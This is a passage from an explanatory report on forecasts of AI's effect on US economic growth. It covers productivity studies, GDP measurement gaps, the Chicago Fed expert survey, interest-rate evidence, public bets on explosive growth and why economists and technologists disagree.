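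GSFM's explanation could account for about a third of the 0.8-point acceleration in productivity, but only since mid-2024, two years after the acceleration began. Producing the domestic part of the extra equipment would have raised output per hour by only about 0.14 points a year, even if it had taken no hours of work. The equipment also adds to capital per worker. Extra spending of 1.3 per cent of GDP increases a capital stock worth 3.5 times GDP by about 0.4 per cent a year before wear, which by the capital-deepening rule raises labour productivity by another 0.15 points.

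Building data centres also could not produce explosive growth by itself. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) suggests that data centres could require investment of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year until 2032. If investment rose from 2.5 to 3.6 per cent of GDP, and three-quarters of the increase were spent on imports, GDP would get a one-time increase of about 0.3 per cent.

### Studies that look for a productivity effect

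If AI is raising productivity, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Syverson tests this by comparing the change in each US sector's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of its firms that used AI in 2025. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception is retail, where productivity accelerated sharply with little use of AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and less likely to be due to chance, though Syverson admits that dropping a sector that doesn't fit the pattern puts him on "thin statistical ice".

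Another problem with the test is that almost half of the 2019–25 period came before ChatGPT's release. Information and finance firms were early users of AI, but they also gained from the move to remote work, so the positive correlation could reflect the pandemic. A stronger version would use only the years since 2023 and check that the same sectors were not already outperforming the others before then.

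Studies that ask firms directly find small effects or none. In the survey by Yotzov and his co-authors, nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity. Research teams at the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University carried out the survey between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The result does not rule out mainstream forecasts. If the remaining tenth of firms had each become 5 per cent more productive, the average gain would be 0.5 per cent over three years, more than Acemoglu's estimate implies for the same period.

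*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms and found a more positive picture. Executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and high-skill services. But the measured gains were smaller than those executives perceived, much as in METR's trial with programmers. The gains seemed to come more from new products and extra demand than from lower costs. Task-based forecasts assume the opposite, so they may leave out much of what firms gain from AI.

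Results for whole firms are weaker than those from experiments on single tasks, and there are good reasons to expect this. Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that experimenters often tell people to use AI and train them to use it, whereas ordinary workers have to find out for themselves when it helps. Rinehart (2026) stressed in testimony to the US Senate that firms also need to make other investments before faster tasks raise output. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for a report but the client still waits a week for a signature, the firm produces no more reports.

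Firm-level studies can also miss real effects. Firms that adopt AI early tend to be well run already, so comparing them with other firms can make AI look better than it is. Comparing each firm with its own past avoids that problem but leaves only two or three years of data, in which a gain of 1 per cent is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales. The finding of "no effect" is therefore good evidence against gains of 10 or 20 per cent at typical firms, but hardly any against gains of 1 per cent.

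### What GDP misses or records late

Defenders of the large forecasts sometimes reply that AI has already had big effects that GDP does not capture. The strength of this reply depends on the size of each of the effects GDP leaves out.

Free services are the most familiar example of a benefit that GDP misses. GDP values a product at what people pay for it, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing, however useful it is. If 100 million Americans used free chatbots and each valued them at $20 a month, the missing benefit would be $24 billion a year, or less than 0.1 per cent of GDP. At $100 a month it would be about 0.4 per cent. That is as large as some mainstream estimates of AI's whole effect so far, but too small to explain how a fast takeoff could be missing from the GDP data.

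GDP can fall when people use AI to do work at home that they used to pay for. If a couple use AI to write their wills instead of paying a lawyer $500, they have the same wills and an extra $500, but GDP is $500 lower until the lawyer finds other work. Suppose households now pay for legal, tax and tutoring work worth 2 per cent of GDP, and AI led them to do a tenth of it themselves. The loss would be 0.2 per cent of GDP, spread over the years the change took.

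Statisticians also have to decide whether a higher price reflects a better product or just inflation. Carollo and colleagues find that software prices have risen recently, perhaps partly because software now includes AI features. If software is 2 per cent of the economy and statisticians mistake a 10 per cent improvement for a price rise, they understate GDP by 0.2 per cent. The error would be much larger if AI improved health care or education, whose quality is very hard to measure. If statisticians missed an improvement of 2 per cent a year in services worth a quarter of GDP, they would understate annual growth by half a percentage point.

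The largest potential error concerns *intangible investment*, which is spending on things like staff training and new ways of organising work. If a company pays ten employees to build an office, GDP includes the office, but if it pays them to redesign its work around AI, GDP leaves out the new design, which may be worth just as much. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, because it counts the employees' hours but not what they made. Later the redesigned company produces more with no visible increase in capital, so measured productivity grows too fast. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock call this dip and rise the *productivity J-curve*.

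For earlier technologies, they found that the dip could last well over a decade, with a total error of 10 per cent or more. An error of 10 per cent that built up over ten years would hide about one percentage point of growth a year, enough to conceal the gain predicted by any of the official forecasts. A rough calculation for AI gives a similar order of magnitude. If every dollar of extra data-centre spending had come with a dollar's worth of unmeasured reorganisation, true GDP would now be 1.3 per cent above the official figure, and growth since mid-2024 would have been about 0.6 percentage points a year higher than reported.

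Even so, the J-curve could not hide explosive growth for long. The error in the growth rate depends on how fast unmeasured investment is rising, not on its level. To hide ten percentage points of growth a year, unmeasured investment would have to rise by about 10 per cent of GDP every year. Within five years, roughly half of the country's work would be reorganisation that GDP doesn't count.

The theory is also hard to test during the dip, because productivity would be weak whether or not AI was about to raise it. Slok wrote that the J-curve may exist for AI, and "Maybe not." The usual precedent is the computer. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Fortune, 2026), and a productivity boom followed about eight years later. But US productivity growth has risen since 2022, so applying the J-curve to AI today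 requires a different claim from Solow's, that true growth is even faster than the official figures show.

The Baumol effect could hide very rapid growth in an industry's output from GDP data, although it is not a measurement error. An industry with 1 per cent of spending that grows by 50 per cent a year adds half a percentage point to GDP growth. If its prices fall so far that its share of spending drops to 0.2 per cent, the same growth adds only a tenth of a point. Output of robots or computing power could therefore multiply for years while GDP growth stayed moderate. Physical quantities, such as the number of robots built or the electricity generated, can reveal such growth because they are not weighted by price.

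### What each forecast predicts for 2027 and 2028

The table shows how much AI would add to growth in each of the next two years, and the resulting total US growth rate. The Anthropic rows are approximate because they are interpolated between the starting values and the 2030 results of its scenarios. The OECD row assumes that hours worked stay on their baseline path.

| Forecast | Points from AI, 2027 | Points from AI, 2028 | GDP growth, 2027 | GDP growth, 2028 |
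|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 1.8% | about 1.8% |
| Penn Wharton | under 0.2 | under 0.2 | 2.0–2.2% | 2.0–2.2% |
| OECD, most exposed countries | 0.4–1.3 | 0.4–1.3 | 2.4–3.3% | 2.4–3.3% |
| Anthropic, "modest" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Anthropic, "substantial" | 1 | 2 | 3% | 4% |
| Anthropic, "extreme" | 2–4 | 6–8 | 4–6% | 8–10% |

Only the effects in the last two rows would stand out from normal variation by the end of 2028. If growth in a typical year is about one point away from its trend for reasons unrelated to AI, it takes roughly 4 ÷ (effect)² years of data to be reasonably sure that an effect is real. A two-point effect would take one year to detect, a one-point effect four years, a half-point effect 16 years, and CBO's tenth of a point 400 years. Detection would take longer in practice, because this calculation treats the trend as known.

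The figures to date cannot distinguish between the mainstream forecasts, mainly because the underlying trend in productivity growth is disputed. If productivity would have grown by 1.5 per cent a year without AI, as it did in the 2010s, then growth of 2.4 per cent over the past year leaves 0.9 points to explain, which is well inside the OECD's range. If the trend is the post-war average of 2.2 per cent, only 0.2 points remain, and the CBO or Penn Wharton forecast looks more accurate.

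Swings in AI spending could also mislead people in either direction. In Furman's simulations, a boom that keeps growing would increase its boost to GDP from 0.3 per cent now to 0.7 per cent by the end of 2028. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. A crash of that size could cancel out a real productivity gain of the kind the OECD expects, but it would be too small to hide Anthropic's extreme scenario.

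Most fast-takeoff forecasts do not predict anything unusual for 2027 or 2028. Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent growth comes after full automation, which they allow 20 years to arrive, and Amodei gave no date for his 10 to 15 per cent. Ordinary growth in 2028 would count against Musk's prediction of double-digit growth by mid-2027 and Anthropic's extreme scenario, but not against forecasts with later dates or none. The Federal Reserve (2026) finds that financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI, while output and employment data so far show limited signs of a broad transformation. Investors may be wrong, or they may be paying for profits they expect in the 2030s, and two more years of GDP figures might not show which is true.

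## Putting probabilities on the outcomes

A scenario describes what would follow if its assumptions held. Turning it into a forecast requires estimating how likely those assumptions are. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their three scenarios, and Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent applies only if machines can do all work. Two people who agree on every equation can still publish very different forecasts if one puts the chance of full automation by 2040 at 5 per cent and the other at 80 per cent. Surveys, bond prices and bets give some evidence of what people believe.

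### The Chicago Fed survey

The most detailed evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest worked in policy research.

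The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 per cent of the experts the researchers contacted completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this, which changed the growth forecasts fairly little.

They described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
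|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Rapid improvements to technologies such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research in months, weeks or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Load and unload a dishwasher in any US home as fast as most people | Do housework in any home better than most people, and the full range of factory work |
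| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

These levels describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but regulation or slow adoption might still keep AI out of most workplaces.

The researchers asked respondents how likely a panel of experts in 2030 would be to choose each scenario as the best match for the world. They also showed respondents the preliminary estimates of an earlier expert panel, which gave the rapid-progress scenario a 22 per cent probability. Economists gave it a lower probability, and superforecasters the lowest, at 13 per cent.

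Respondents then forecast average growth for 2025–29 and 2045–49, first overall and then for each scenario. They gave a middle value that they thought growth was equally likely to be above or below. For the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, they also gave a low value (the 10th percentile) and a high one (the 90th). The table shows the median answers.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if rapid | Low to high, 2045–49, if rapid |
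|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' scenario forecasts of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 per cent growth average 2.5 per cent when weighted by probability, which is consistent with their overall forecast for 2025–29. The overall forecast is about half a point above most official baselines. No group's median forecast is close to 10 per cent growth, even with rapid AI progress.

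The public's forecasts also depend heavily on the question. Ordinary people who were asked directly about growth gave a figure close to the recent average, but Korinek and colleagues collected answers from US adults about AI's abilities that implied a typical GDP gain of 8.6 per cent by 2030.

If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect labour productivity in non-farm businesses to grow by 4.0 per cent a year in the late 2040s, faster than the 3.5 per cent they expect for GDP. One reason for the difference is that they expect the share of adults in work or looking for it to fall from about 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050. The researchers attribute roughly half of this fall to AI.

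Economists attributed their moderate forecasts to ageing populations, lower immigration and trade wars, as well as slow adoption and shortages of chips and energy. Some thought rapid progress could itself reduce growth by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working. According to the institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, respondents with the highest growth forecasts emphasised scientific breakthroughs. A few doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, since it is unclear whether it would include economic expansion into space.

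The survey's forecasts of AI use already look low. Economists expected people to use generative AI for 10 per cent of US work hours by 2030, or 24 per cent if AI progressed rapidly. A later survey of workers found that the figure was 6.3 per cent in May 2026. Use would need to grow by only about 14 per cent a year to reach 10 per cent by 2030, and by about 45 per cent a year to reach 24 per cent.

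The institute has since published new results. In February 2026, members of its regular expert panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were about the same. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a finding from October that roughly four in five people in every group expected little change in the world between 2026 and the end of 2030. This fits the moderate growth forecasts, but it does not rule out a sizeable effect, because an economy 8 per cent larger than its baseline, as in Anthropic's substantial scenario, might look much like today's to most people.

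### What the experts disagree about

Experts could disagree about growth because they expect AI to develop differently, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. The Chicago Fed researchers separated these two explanations by breaking down the *variance* of the forecasts, which measures how spread out they are.

The method is easiest to follow as a lottery. Draw one of the scenarios, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that this economist considers possible in that scenario. If someone repeated the draw many times, the growth rates would vary for four reasons:

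| Source of variation in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation therefore comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, rather than from disagreement among them. Their disagreements are almost entirely about how AI will affect the economy.

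The last row is so small because rapid progress adds only about one point to the economists' typical growth forecast for 2025–29. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of less than 7 per cent, and another quarter gave it more than 20 per cent, but moving from 7 to 20 per cent raises the average forecast by only 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario differed much more, with the middle half running from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent, a range of 1.6 points.

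Some choices in the calculation make disagreement about AI look smaller than it is. The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress appear to disagree only about economics. A rough correction would move almost two percentage points of the variance from the second row to the fourth, but disagreement about economics would still be about seven times as large as disagreement about AI. The researchers also capped growth at 10 per cent to limit the influence of outliers, which is sensible for most purposes but removes the range where the fast-takeoff forecasts lie.

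Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, had reached the opposite conclusion, that forecasters mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. He based this on what published forecasts assume. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) points out that Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's both extrapolate from existing AI and effectively assume that it will not get better. GATE's 30 per cent depends on AI that can eventually do everything. Acemoglu's formula would give a much larger number if he used the AI abilities that GATE assumes.

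Cunningham is right about the published figures, but the survey is better evidence of what people believe because it asked everyone about the same scenarios for AI progress. Economists put the probability of moderate or rapid progress at 61 per cent, and AI experts put it at 62 per cent. But if progress is rapid, the AI experts expected growth of 5.3 per cent in the late 2040s, while the economists expected 3.5 per cent. Cunningham also reports that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expect fast progress in AI but only small changes in economic measures, which fits the survey's conclusion better than his own.

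The survey cannot show why the insiders who expect the fastest growth differ from everyone else, because few people in its groups hold such views. Someone who expects 20 per cent growth may disagree with the typical economist about both the technology and its effects.

### How strong the "rapid" scenario is

The survey's "rapid" scenario describes AI that is strong in most respects, so its forecast of 3.5 per cent growth is relevant to the fast-takeoff claims. The scenario includes AI that manages companies as well as highly competent chief executives do, and robots that can do the full range of factory work. Anthropic's extreme scenario has AI in office work alone, yet reaches growth of over 15 per cent.

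The scenario stops short of superintelligence. People still set the overall direction, and it includes nothing like the 250-fold or 2,000-fold speed-up of research in *AI 2027*. It also specifies what one robot can do but not how many robots exist. Respondents who departed from the scenario mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than it describes, so some of them were forecasting growth with weaker robots.

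The dates of the growth questions matter even more. The first period ends at the start of 2030, almost a year before AI has to reach the scenario's abilities, and the second starts in 2045, so the questions skip the years between. An economist who expected growth of 15 per cent in the 2030s, then a return to 3.5 per cent as tasks that still needed humans held the economy back, would have given the same answers as one who expected no boom. The researchers calculate that US GDP would be 25 per cent higher in 2050 with rapid progress than in the overall forecast, but they assume that growth moves in a straight line from the first rate to the second.

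The survey is therefore good evidence that most economists do not expect *lasting* explosive growth, even from AI that can do nearly all work. It is much weaker evidence about a burst of growth in the 2030s, which several of the models predict. A question about the highest growth rate in any single year before 2050 would help a good deal.

### How a small chance of fast growth changes the average

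A median forecast, such as CBO's, may not reflect a small chance of very fast growth. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95 per cent chance to growth of 2 per cent a year and a 5 per cent chance to growth of 20 per cent. Her median is 2 per cent, but her mean, or *expected value*, is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20, or 2.9 per cent.

The gap between the two widens over time because growth compounds. The table starts from a US economy of 31 trillion dollars:

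| Years ahead | Median GDP (trillion dollars) | Mean GDP (trillion dollars) | Steady growth that would produce the mean | Share of the mean that comes from the fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 2.9% | 6% |
| 10 | 37.8 | 45.5 | 3.9% | 21% |
| 20 | 46.1 | 103 | 6.2% | 58% |

This forecaster could write in one report that AI will probably leave growth at 2 per cent, and in another that expected GDP in 20 years is more than twice the baseline. Both claims would follow from the same probabilities, even though they would seem to take opposite sides of the debate.

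The Chicago Fed survey could not have detected a forecaster who saw a 5 per cent chance of 20 per cent growth. For 2025–29, the typical economist gave low, middle and high values of 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0 per cent. The high value leaves a 10 per cent chance of faster growth, so that forecaster could have given exactly the same answers. To calculate the variance, the researchers then fitted a bell curve to each person's three values, and on the curve that fits these answers, growth of 20 per cent is practically impossible.

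The published figure is also a median across people. If 40 of 100 economists were certain of 20 per cent growth and the other 60 were certain of 2 per cent, the median would be 2 per cent.

The survey gives a rough idea of how likely economists think very fast growth is. Their pooled forecasts for the late 2040s give a 10 per cent chance of growth above 8.4 per cent if AI progress is rapid. Multiplying that by the 14 per cent chance of rapid progress gives 1.4 per cent. The total would be somewhat higher, because growth could also exceed that rate in the other scenarios. Even if growth were 20 per cent in all of those 1.4 per cent of cases, the mean growth rate would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

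The mean has a weakness too, because it depends heavily on a probability nobody can measure well. If the forecaster in the table lowered that probability from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, her mean GDP in 20 years would fall from 103 trillion dollars to 57 trillion. Readers need the probability as well as the mean, and very few published forecasts give it.

### What interest rates suggest

Bond prices give some indication of the growth investors expect. In a 2024 paper, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if markets expected transformative AI, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should already be rising. Someone who expects to be six times as rich in ten years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If many people expected this, lenders could charge much higher rates.

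Interest rates would also be high if people expected AI to cause human extinction, since saving would then be pointless. A high rate therefore wouldn't show whether investors expected a boom or a catastrophe, but a low rate is evidence that they expect neither. Cunningham noted in October 2025 that rates had not risen, though he warned that asset prices are hard to interpret. He also cites earlier tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for other signs of an approaching singularity, such as accelerating growth and a rising capital share, and found little evidence of them.

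How much this rules out depends on how far rates would move. In a simple version of the theory, a person who is six times as rich values an extra dollar a sixth as much. The table shows how much real interest rates would then rise if investors gave various probabilities to 20 per cent growth that starts now, with 2 per cent growth as the alternative:

| Chance of 20% growth | Rise in ten-year real rate (points) | Rise in thirty-year real rate (points) |
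|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 18 | 18 |

A small probability of a boom has only a tiny effect on the ten-year rate. People buy safe bonds mainly for futures in which they will need the money, so the chance of a future in which everyone is extremely rich hardly affects what they will pay. Ordinary changes in central bank policy or government debt could easily hide a rise of 0.2 or 0.4 percentage points. If investors expected the boom to start in 2035, the rate would move even less.

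Low interest rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of an imminent takeoff, but they provide almost no evidence about whether investors give it a 5 per cent chance or none.

The theory also assumes that bond buyers expect to share in the boom. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income hardly changes while GDP rises by a third. Office workers who feared that outcome would save more, which would push rates down. Owners of capital would want to save less, so the net effect on rates could be small. This objection weakens the test but does not reverse it, because most financial wealth belongs to people who would gain.

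In the podcast episode *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, the economist Noah Smith largely accepts the absence of soaring interest rates as evidence that markets expect significant growth but not a transformation. He thinks limits on land and energy, along with Baumol's effect, explain why. But the same prices would also be consistent with investors not having thought about explosive growth, so the agreement between markets and economists only modestly supports the economists' reasons.

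### Bets on explosive growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that Moll and four others agreed in August 2026, including a precise definition of fast growth. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Measuring from the peak excludes a rebound from a recession. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems too.

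The philosopher William MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. In separate bets on the same terms, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) later reported that Moll would pay $80,000 or receive $20,000. It also lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as betting on fast growth and Robin Hanson as betting against it. Aschenbrenner used Hanson's estimates of past growth accelerations to support his own forecast, so a person can accept those estimates without expecting explosive growth by 2033.

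At odds of four to one, the fast side makes money on average if the true chance is above 20 per cent, and Moll's side does if it is below. The bet therefore shows only whether each person thinks the chance is above or below 20 per cent. Moll might think it is 15 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

Even the 20 per cent is approximate, because money may be worth less to the winners if the economy grows that fast. If a dollar were worth half as much to them, both sides would break even at a probability of 33 per cent. The terms adjust the stakes for inflation but not for this effect. The bet also has no escrow, so each side has to trust the other to pay.

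Growth of 15 per cent in a year is a high threshold, which the United States last reached during the mobilisation for the Second World War. Anthropic's extreme scenario would only just exceed it, around the start of 2030. Moll would win even if GDP per person grew by 12 per cent a year from 2028 to 2033, a total rise of 76 per cent. A win for Moll would also be consistent with many of the fast-takeoff forecasts, including Amodei's 10 to 15 per cent and any forecast of a boom that starts in the late 2030s.

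An earlier bet has the same four-to-one odds, but a higher threshold and a period almost three times as long. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes the wager, between Ted Sanders and Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote GATE. Barnett wins if gross world product or world energy use rises more than 30 per cent above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. The energy condition protects him if official statistics miss the boom. The stakes are shares of a stock-market fund, $4,000 worth against $1,000, so the payout would grow if share prices rose.

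### Why neither side persuades the other

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to bring the two sides together. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a tournament the institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance at 5 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 25 per cent.

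The participants then read each other's arguments. They could win rewards for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to understand the opposing case. Afterwards the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 per cent while the AI experts' was still 25 per cent, so the experts' median had gone from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

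People who had to answer dozens of questions may have had too little time for this one, so the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI for two months. Each spent 20 to 80 hours on it and had to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

Clancy, who took the sceptical side in Asterisk's 2023 debate with Besiroglu, writes in the article that the same arguments about bottlenecks and adoption are still being made. In the debate, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Both assumed that AI was already in use throughout the economy, so, like the economists in the Chicago Fed survey, they disagreed about its effects rather than about when it would arrive.

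| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | World growth above 15% in some year before 2100 | 2.5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | World growth above 15% in some year before 2100 | 25% |
| Clancy, 2023 | Explosive growth, once AI is in use throughout the economy | 10–20% |
| Besiroglu, 2023 | Explosive growth, once AI automates most human tasks | 65% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Explosive growth by 2100, if AI can broadly replace human labour | about 50% |

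A probability stated with "once" or "if" has to be multiplied by the chance that the condition holds to get the overall probability. Someone who gave AI an 80 per cent chance of automating most tasks this century, and accepted Clancy's odds of 10 to 20 per cent for explosive growth if it does, would put the overall chance of explosive growth at 8 to 16 per cent.

According to Asterisk, the deadlock persists because the arguments are weak, so people are right not to move far from their *priors*, the probabilities they held before hearing them. Those priors come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. Jones and Tonetti's model illustrates the problem because it produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others. Readers who disagree about which assumptions are more plausible can each take the model as support for the view they already held.

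Two reasonable people can agree on what new evidence means and still disagree widely about how likely explosive growth is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies a person's *odds* (the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false) by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true. Suppose an AI expert and a superforecaster both judge some new evidence to be twice as likely in a world heading for explosive growth. The expert, who starts at 25 per cent, moves to 40, and the superforecaster, who starts at 2.5 per cent, moves to about 5. The gap between them grows from about 22 points to 35. The evidence would have to be 13 times as likely in the explosive world to bring the superforecaster up to even 25 per cent.

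This account also fits the institute's later results. Experts can watch AI improve every few months, and by February 2026 they had raised their probability of rapid progress. But they have never seen an economy in which machines can do most work, so better AI has given them little reason to change their minds about how such an economy would grow.
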